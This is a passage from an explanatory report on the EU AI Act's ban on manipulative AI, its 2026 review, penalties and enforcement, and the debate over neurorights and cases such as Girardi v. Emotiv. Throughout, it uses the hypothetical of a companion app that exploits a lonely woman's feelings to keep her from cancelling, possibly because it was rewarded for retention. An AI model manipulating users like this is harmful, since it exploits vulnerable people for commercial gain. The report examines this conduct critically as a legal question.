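Point (b) does not cover the lonely woman's case. The European Commission says loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation, because anyone may experience it, although exploiting it may still violate point (a). Extreme poverty does qualify, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may too. If the app had targeted her because she was in debt, or had exploited a decline in her mental abilities due to old age, point (b) could apply, but again only if the harm was significant.

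Children have stronger protection. The Commission warns that they easily become attached to AI systems and that risks acceptable for adults are often unacceptable for them. Its examples include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a system that simulates emotions and makes children unhealthily attached to it. A 14-year-old who received the same plea as the woman would therefore have a better case, especially if the app had made her anxious or dependent.

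### The 2026 review

The Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. The first review is the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, dated 20 May 2026. Officials screened 3,791 incidents recorded between January 2024 and May 2025 in a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Almost half either fell outside the AI Act or were dealt with sufficiently by other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look, and roughly two-thirds of those concerned practices that Article 5 bans or that might need to be added to it.

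The database relies mostly on media reports and gives only short summaries, so it records fake images and fraud better than manipulation, which victims may never notice and newspapers may never hear about. Manipulation's small part in the review is therefore weak evidence that manipulation is rare.

At a meeting in May 2025, most member states saw no need to change the list of bans yet, and nine confirmed this in writing. They said they had too little experience of the bans to judge them. A public consultation drew 547 responses, and just over 10% of them proposed further bans. Several respondents raised concerns about AI companions and mental health chatbots. The European Commission replied that points (a) and (b) may already cover companions that manipulate people harmfully, and decided to monitor such products closely in the coming years.

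The review identified only one potential gap in Article 5: AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. The European Commission concluded that points (a) and (b) did not cover these systems, because they do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. Point (a) applies only when an AI system causes harm by influencing what someone does, however serious the harm.

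The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (8 July 2026) closed this gap by adding two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, one on non-consensual sexual imagery of identifiable people and one on child sexual abuse material. It does not change the wording of points (a) and (b).

### Penalties and enforcement

Breaking any of the bans in Article 5 carries the highest fines in the Act, up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99(6) caps the fine at the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of 5 million euros would face a maximum fine of 350,000 euros.

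Sources give different dates for when these penalties began, because the Act introduced its rules in stages:

| Date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | The chapter on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | The chapter on market surveillance, including powers to investigate and the right to complain |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans |

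Article 113 of the Act brought the penalties into force a year before the procedures for investigating violations, so the European Commission could write in May 2026 that the enforcement rules did not yet apply. Member states were due to designate their enforcement authorities by 2 August 2025, but some had still not finished by the time of the review. The date for the new bans comes from a law firm's summary, Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

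Since August 2026 the woman has been able to complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. This is better than arguing from a transcript because the authority can demand internal documents, which might show whether the company rewarded its model for preventing cancellations. But a fine would not return her savings, so for compensation she would have to rely on other laws, such as those on product liability.

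Which authority handles her complaint depends on who built the app. Under changes the European Parliament and Council made in July 2026, the Commission's AI Office is solely responsible, with some exceptions, for apps whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. It is also responsible for AI systems built into very large online platforms. If a start-up had built the companion on another company's model, the national authority would normally be in charge. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the supervision system "highly fragmented and decentralized".

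### Are the terms too vague to enforce?

Critics say the ban's terms are too imprecise. The Act does not define subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, nor does it define significant harm or vulnerability. In *Prohibited practices under the AI Act*, the lawyers Evans and Nance welcome the guidelines as "much-needed clarity" but find that some questions about the bans remain open.

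The European Commission's guidelines add to the uncertainty on some points. They say that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, but they also call for a comprehensive approach to harm that includes indirect and systemic effects. One of their examples of manipulation is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to a person's data and influences their choices "to a point of creating significant harm". It is hard to tell from this example whether the tailoring is manipulative in itself or only when it causes harm.

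A law with vague terms can still be enforced. Consumer law has long relied on the equally vague term "average consumer", which judges have made more precise case by case. In *Compass Banca* (2024), for example, the Court of Justice held that the term allows for cognitive biases that impair people's decisions. The AI Act also clearly applies to some products, such as the toy that encourages children to do dangerous things. But judges need cases before they can clarify a law, and until then a company with a product like the companion app cannot know how much pleading the Act allows.

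The two new bans show that legislators can be more precise. They specify what an image must depict to be banned, what kind of consent makes it legal, and when a provider's safeguards are adequate. A similarly precise rule against emotional pleas to users trying to leave would be much easier to enforce than point (a), though companies could switch to tactics the rule did not mention.

### The free-speech objection

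Some people would object to the ban even if its terms were clear. They argue that adults have a right to hear persuasion and judge it for themselves, even when it is emotional or one-sided. Article 10 of the ECHR protects the freedom to receive information and ideas as well as to express them. If officials can decide that a message is too manipulative for the public, they could use that power against opinions they dislike.

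The best reply is that point (a) restricts techniques that cause harm, whatever opinion they promote. A chatbot may argue for or against immigration, and may appeal to emotions as well as reason. The European Commission says that lawful persuasion falls outside the ban and that advertising is not manipulative in itself. The reply is convincing for the companion app, because the woman cannot judge an influence for herself if she does not know that the app has inferred her loneliness and is using it. Banning the plea would not deprive her of any information either, since the company could still tell her why she might want to stay.

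The case for the ban is less convincing for political speech. An authority must judge the content of what a chatbot said, and decide that it was false or misleading, to find that the chatbot used a deceptive technique. Authorities would often face this question, because the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The European Commission also describes persuasion as transparent, accurate and beneficial to both sides, and many election campaigns would not meet that standard.

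A campaign that fails that standard is illegal only if the authority also shows significant harm. This requirement is the ban's main protection for political speech, but it may also allow a chatbot to change someone's political beliefs by hidden means without breaking the law.

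## Neurotechnology and the case for new rights over the mind

A chatbot can influence people only through what they read or hear, so they have some chance to notice the message and reject it. Neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or alter activity in the brain and nerves, does not depend on a message. Some devices record brain signals, which AI software uses to infer something about the person's mental state. Others stimulate the brain or nerves to change those signals. In Shaheed's terms, recording without consent raises the problem of forced disclosure, and stimulation without consent is modification.

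### What the devices can do

Most consumer neurotechnology uses electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. To decode these signals, researchers record people doing known tasks and train software to find the pattern that goes with each task. The software uses these patterns to classify new recordings, so its output is a statistical guess rather than a transcript of someone's thoughts. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) describes an early example that used brain scans. Volunteers secretly decided whether to add or subtract two numbers, and researchers correctly identified their choice 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

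Many decoding capabilities remain "unevenly developed" across devices and uses, according to a 2026 statement by the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission (Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*). AI can find patterns linked to perception, attention and the intention to act, but these are not direct evidence of what a person is thinking or whether they are telling the truth (Medvedev, 2026, in the Russian state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*). The Insight, a consumer headset made by the US company Emotiv, gives users performance scores, detects facial expressions and lets them control software with "mental commands", according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* (2026). Klawans (2026), in *The UN warns about 'mind-reading' technology*, concludes that people's inner thoughts are "mostly safe for now".

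Unreliable decoding can still hurt people if the authorities believe it. Police in India have used a brain-wave test on suspects since the 2000s. The suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime while software looks for signs that the suspect experienced the events (Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026)). In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing anyone to take a closely related test violated the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. Suspects may still agree to be tested, and some ask to be, hoping to clear their names.

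Brain stimulation already changes how some people feel and think. Surgeons treat Parkinson's disease with deep brain stimulation, which delivers electrical pulses through implanted electrodes. In one study that Ienca and Andorno cite, more than half of the patients felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves afterwards, and one said, "I feel like a robot." In another, researchers used a magnetic field to briefly suppress activity in one brain region, and volunteers came to view criticism of their country more favourably. This technique is poorly suited to secret persuasion because someone has to hold a magnetic coil against the person's head.

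### Ienca and Andorno's four rights

Ienca and Andorno argue that existing human rights may not be enough to deal with neurotechnology. They propose four rights. One of them, mental integrity, already exists in EU law in a narrower form.

| Right | What it would prevent | Nearest existing protection | What it would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive liberty | Coerced use of neurotechnology | Freedom of thought | An explicit right to refuse such devices |
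| Mental privacy | Unauthorised access to brain data | Privacy and data protection | Protection for brain activity itself, including signals a person cannot control |
| Mental integrity | Unauthorised and harmful manipulation of brain signals | Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | Protection from neurotechnology, beyond the current focus on health and medicine |
| Psychological continuity | Unauthorised changes to personality or identity | The right to identity under Article 8 of the ECHR | Protection even if the change does no harm |

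The argument for mental privacy is that people can choose what to write in a diary but cannot choose which of their brain signals a headset records. Even so, Ienca and Andorno accept that existing data protection rules could in principle cover information decoded from the brain.

Psychological continuity is the most unusual of the four rights. In one of their examples, a hacker takes over a patient's brain implant and changes the patient's emotions or impulses. This might cause no injury, and the patient might even feel better, but someone else would have altered the patient's character.

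Most of this proposal would not help the woman with the companion app. Its right to cognitive liberty concerns neurotechnology, and its right to mental integrity applies only when someone has direct access to brain signals. The right to psychological continuity comes closest to covering her case, because Ienca and Andorno extend it to subliminal advertising. Ienca's later work on digital manipulation also applied cognitive liberty to words and images, so people who invoke it against chatbots are relying on a broader right than the one he and Andorno proposed in 2017.

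### Losing control and suffering harm

Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, also drops the requirement of direct access to the brain. In his version, mental integrity protects people from influences that bypass their reasoning, happen without their informed consent and cause mental harm. Cognitive liberty protects their control over their own minds, whether or not losing it harms them.

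He illustrates the difference with a patient who has a deep brain stimulator and adjusts it with a separate control unit. If a spy briefly takes the unit and changes nothing, the patient still loses control of a device that alters his mind. That violates his cognitive liberty, and also his mental privacy if the spy gains access to information about the patient's condition. It does not violate his mental integrity unless the spy keeps the unit so long that the patient suffers. A hacker who damages the patient's brain by turning up the current violates his cognitive liberty and mental integrity, but not his mental privacy if the hacker learns nothing about him.

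The ban in Article 5 resembles mental integrity because it requires significant harm. Freedom of thought is closer to cognitive liberty if it needs no proof of harm. Under Cassinadri's definitions, an app that bypassed the woman's reasoning could violate her cognitive liberty even if the renewal cost her very little, but it would violate her mental integrity only if it also caused harm such as distress or dependency.

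Cassinadri admits he has no clear threshold for when an influence is significant enough to violate someone's rights. Wearing perfume may slightly affect other people's emotions without engaging their reason, and nobody thinks this violates their rights. A perfume that made everyone fall in love with its wearer would be different. The companion app's plea falls between the two, so separating the rights does not settle her case.

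### *Girardi v. Emotiv*

Chile has gone further than most countries in writing such protections into law. In 2021 it amended its constitution to require the law to especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped initiate the amendment, then sued Emotiv over its Insight headset. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, 2024) calls the resulting ruling the world's first judgment on data from neurotechnology.

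Girardi bought an Insight on Emotiv's website and received it in March 2022. He accepted the company's terms, chose the free licence and recorded his brain activity. Emotiv stored the recordings in its cloud, and the free licence did not let him export them. He argued that this put him at risk of hacking, surveillance, commercial use of his data and being identified from it. He claimed violations of the constitutional guarantees of physical and mental integrity, privacy, freedom of conscience, and property. Emotiv replied that he had consented, that the risks were hypothetical, and that it anonymised the data it kept for research.

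The Santiago Court of Appeals agreed with Emotiv in May 2023, although it told the company to delete Girardi's data, which Emotiv had offered to do. Chile's Supreme Court (2023) reversed the decision in August, holding that scientific research on people requires specific consent, which a customer does not give merely by accepting a product's terms. It also held that the authorities must examine this kind of technology before companies may sell it. The court found violations of integrity and privacy because Emotiv had sold the Insight without all the relevant authorisations and without a health authority evaluation.

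The Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to assess the device. The court did not grant his requests to make Emotiv rewrite its privacy policy and suspend sales until it had done so. Emotiv told the news site Context that it had halted sales in Chile anyway.

The judges decided the case on the handling of data from the headset. They found no violation of freedom of conscience, the guarantee closest to freedom of thought, and did not examine whether the headset had revealed or changed anything Girardi was thinking. As in *Riera Blume*, the ruling helped the applicant but did not develop the law on the forum internum.

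Pino Pino (2025), in *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre "neuroderechos"*, denies that Girardi's case against Emotiv was a neurorights case. He argues that the judges mentioned the new constitutional clause without interpreting it, and that data protection law suited the dispute better. He is right that the judges relied little on the clause. Their finding on consent rested on an ordinary law about scientific research, and they ordered Emotiv to delete data it had already offered to delete.

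In the assessment that the judges ordered, the health authority concluded in 2024 that the Insight headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use. The authority's ordinary powers therefore did not apply. A bill to fill in the details of the constitutional clause was still before the lower house in April 2026. As Stanford Law School points out, Chile protects information derived from brain activity but has not made clear who should supervise the scores and profiles that software produces from it.

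### Do people need new rights?

Supporters of new rights say existing law has gaps. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues argue that data protection law applies only when data can identify someone, and that neither Chile's law nor the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists brain data as a special category. They also say these laws deal with individual pieces of data rather than what software can infer by combining them.

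Opponents would rather interpret the existing rights to freedom of thought and privacy to cover the new devices, as Shaheed hoped a new general comment would help to do. They warn of "rights inflation", the tendency to call everything desirable a human right, which makes people take all human rights less seriously. A government that forced suspects to undergo brain scans could also cite the campaign for new rights as evidence that freedom of thought had never covered such scans.

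Ienca and Andorno take rights inflation seriously and respond with criteria from the international lawyer Philip Alston. He says that a new human right should reflect an important social value, add to existing law without contradicting it, be able to win wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. They think all four rights they propose meet these criteria. They also point to genetics, where UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome recognised a new right not to know one's genetic information, and lawyers adapted older rights to privacy and non-discrimination.

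Cognitive liberty clearly reflects an important value, but it is harder to show that it adds much to existing law. Ienca and Andorno say it cannot be reduced to other rights because every other freedom depends on it. That explains why cognitive liberty matters, but it does not show that freedom of thought fails to protect it. Cognitive liberty is also imprecise as long as nobody can say which influences are serious enough to violate it.

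The case for reinterpreting existing rights is stronger for brain data. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues themselves say that Chile's Supreme Court could have treated it as sensitive data under existing law, much as European lawyers did with genetic data before legislation mentioned it. A new right is easier to justify for stimulation that changes someone without harming them, since Shaheed could say only that such modification "may" violate Article 18, though a new general comment could also settle whether it does. Chile's experience suggests that a new right achieves little until legislators decide which authority will enforce it.

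### What if cognitive liberty is not absolute?

Ienca and Andorno leave open whether cognitive liberty would be absolute, and say that the other three rights may not be. They see good initial reasons to let courts order brain scans of people reasonably suspected of serious crimes, as many courts can already order DNA tests. But the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, whom they quote, wants the skull to be "a domain of absolute privacy", with no exceptions for court orders or national security.

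The suspect might not be able to rely on the right against self-incrimination either. The European Court of Human Rights allows the police to compel evidence that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as blood, but gives much stronger protection against forced answers to questions. A scan that picked up a memory without the suspect saying anything could count as either kind of evidence. If it counted as physical evidence, and the court order overrode the suspect's right to privacy, only an absolute right would stop the scan, so a qualified right to cognitive liberty would not protect the suspect. Judges might also prefer to decide such cases under cognitive liberty, as the newer and more detailed right, and leave freedom of thought as undeveloped as it is now.

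Cassinadri suggests a compromise. Society might justify some interference with cognitive liberty, such as using brain stimulation to restrain a convicted sex offender's urges, but nobody may destroy a person's basic capacity to control their own mind, even with that person's consent. This keeps part of the right absolute, but courts would have to decide where that part begins, and a scan that reads one memory might well fall outside it.

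### Advice and binding law

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, opposes coercion more firmly than Ienca and Andorno do. A UN official presented his report on neurotechnology in justice systems, A/81/351, to the General Assembly on 15 October 2026 (Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026)). Inside BCI reports that Guterres recommends that states prohibit all compulsory or coercive uses of neurotechnology in the administration of justice, including lie detection, software that claims to read thoughts or memories, and brain stimulation. That would rule out the court-ordered scan. He would also bar courts from using brain data obtained in violation of freedom of thought. Where suspects or prisoners agree to a test, he wants courts to scrutinize their consent very strictly, because people in custody are under pressure to cooperate.

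The report also warns that governments could obtain data from gaming and wellness headsets, or use it in court. UN News (2025) says that manufacturers of consumer devices are free to sell such data "without restriction". That is too broad for the EU, where the GDPR limits what companies may do with data that identifies someone, but it explains why the UN is concerned about consumer devices as well as police equipment.

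A report on brain data by the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy cites a resolution in which the UN Human Rights Council recognised that neurotechnology could be used to "access, monitor and manipulate" a person's neural system. In late 2025 UNESCO adopted the first global framework on the ethics of neurotechnology, a recommendation that treats brain data as sensitive (QOSHE's *Neurorights In The Dock* (2026)). The European Group on Ethics wants regulators to look beyond data to the whole system of devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices. None of these documents, nor the Secretary-General's report, binds governments or companies.

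The European Group on Ethics is particularly concerned about feedback loops, in which a system monitors someone's brain, adapts to what it infers and influences them again. If the companion app came with a headset, for example, it could try different pleas and keep the one that produced the strongest response in the woman's brain signals. The binding EU law that applied to her would be much the same as before. The GDPR would restrict what the company did with her data, but the company would probably ask for her consent when she set up the headset. Article 5 would still require significant harm.
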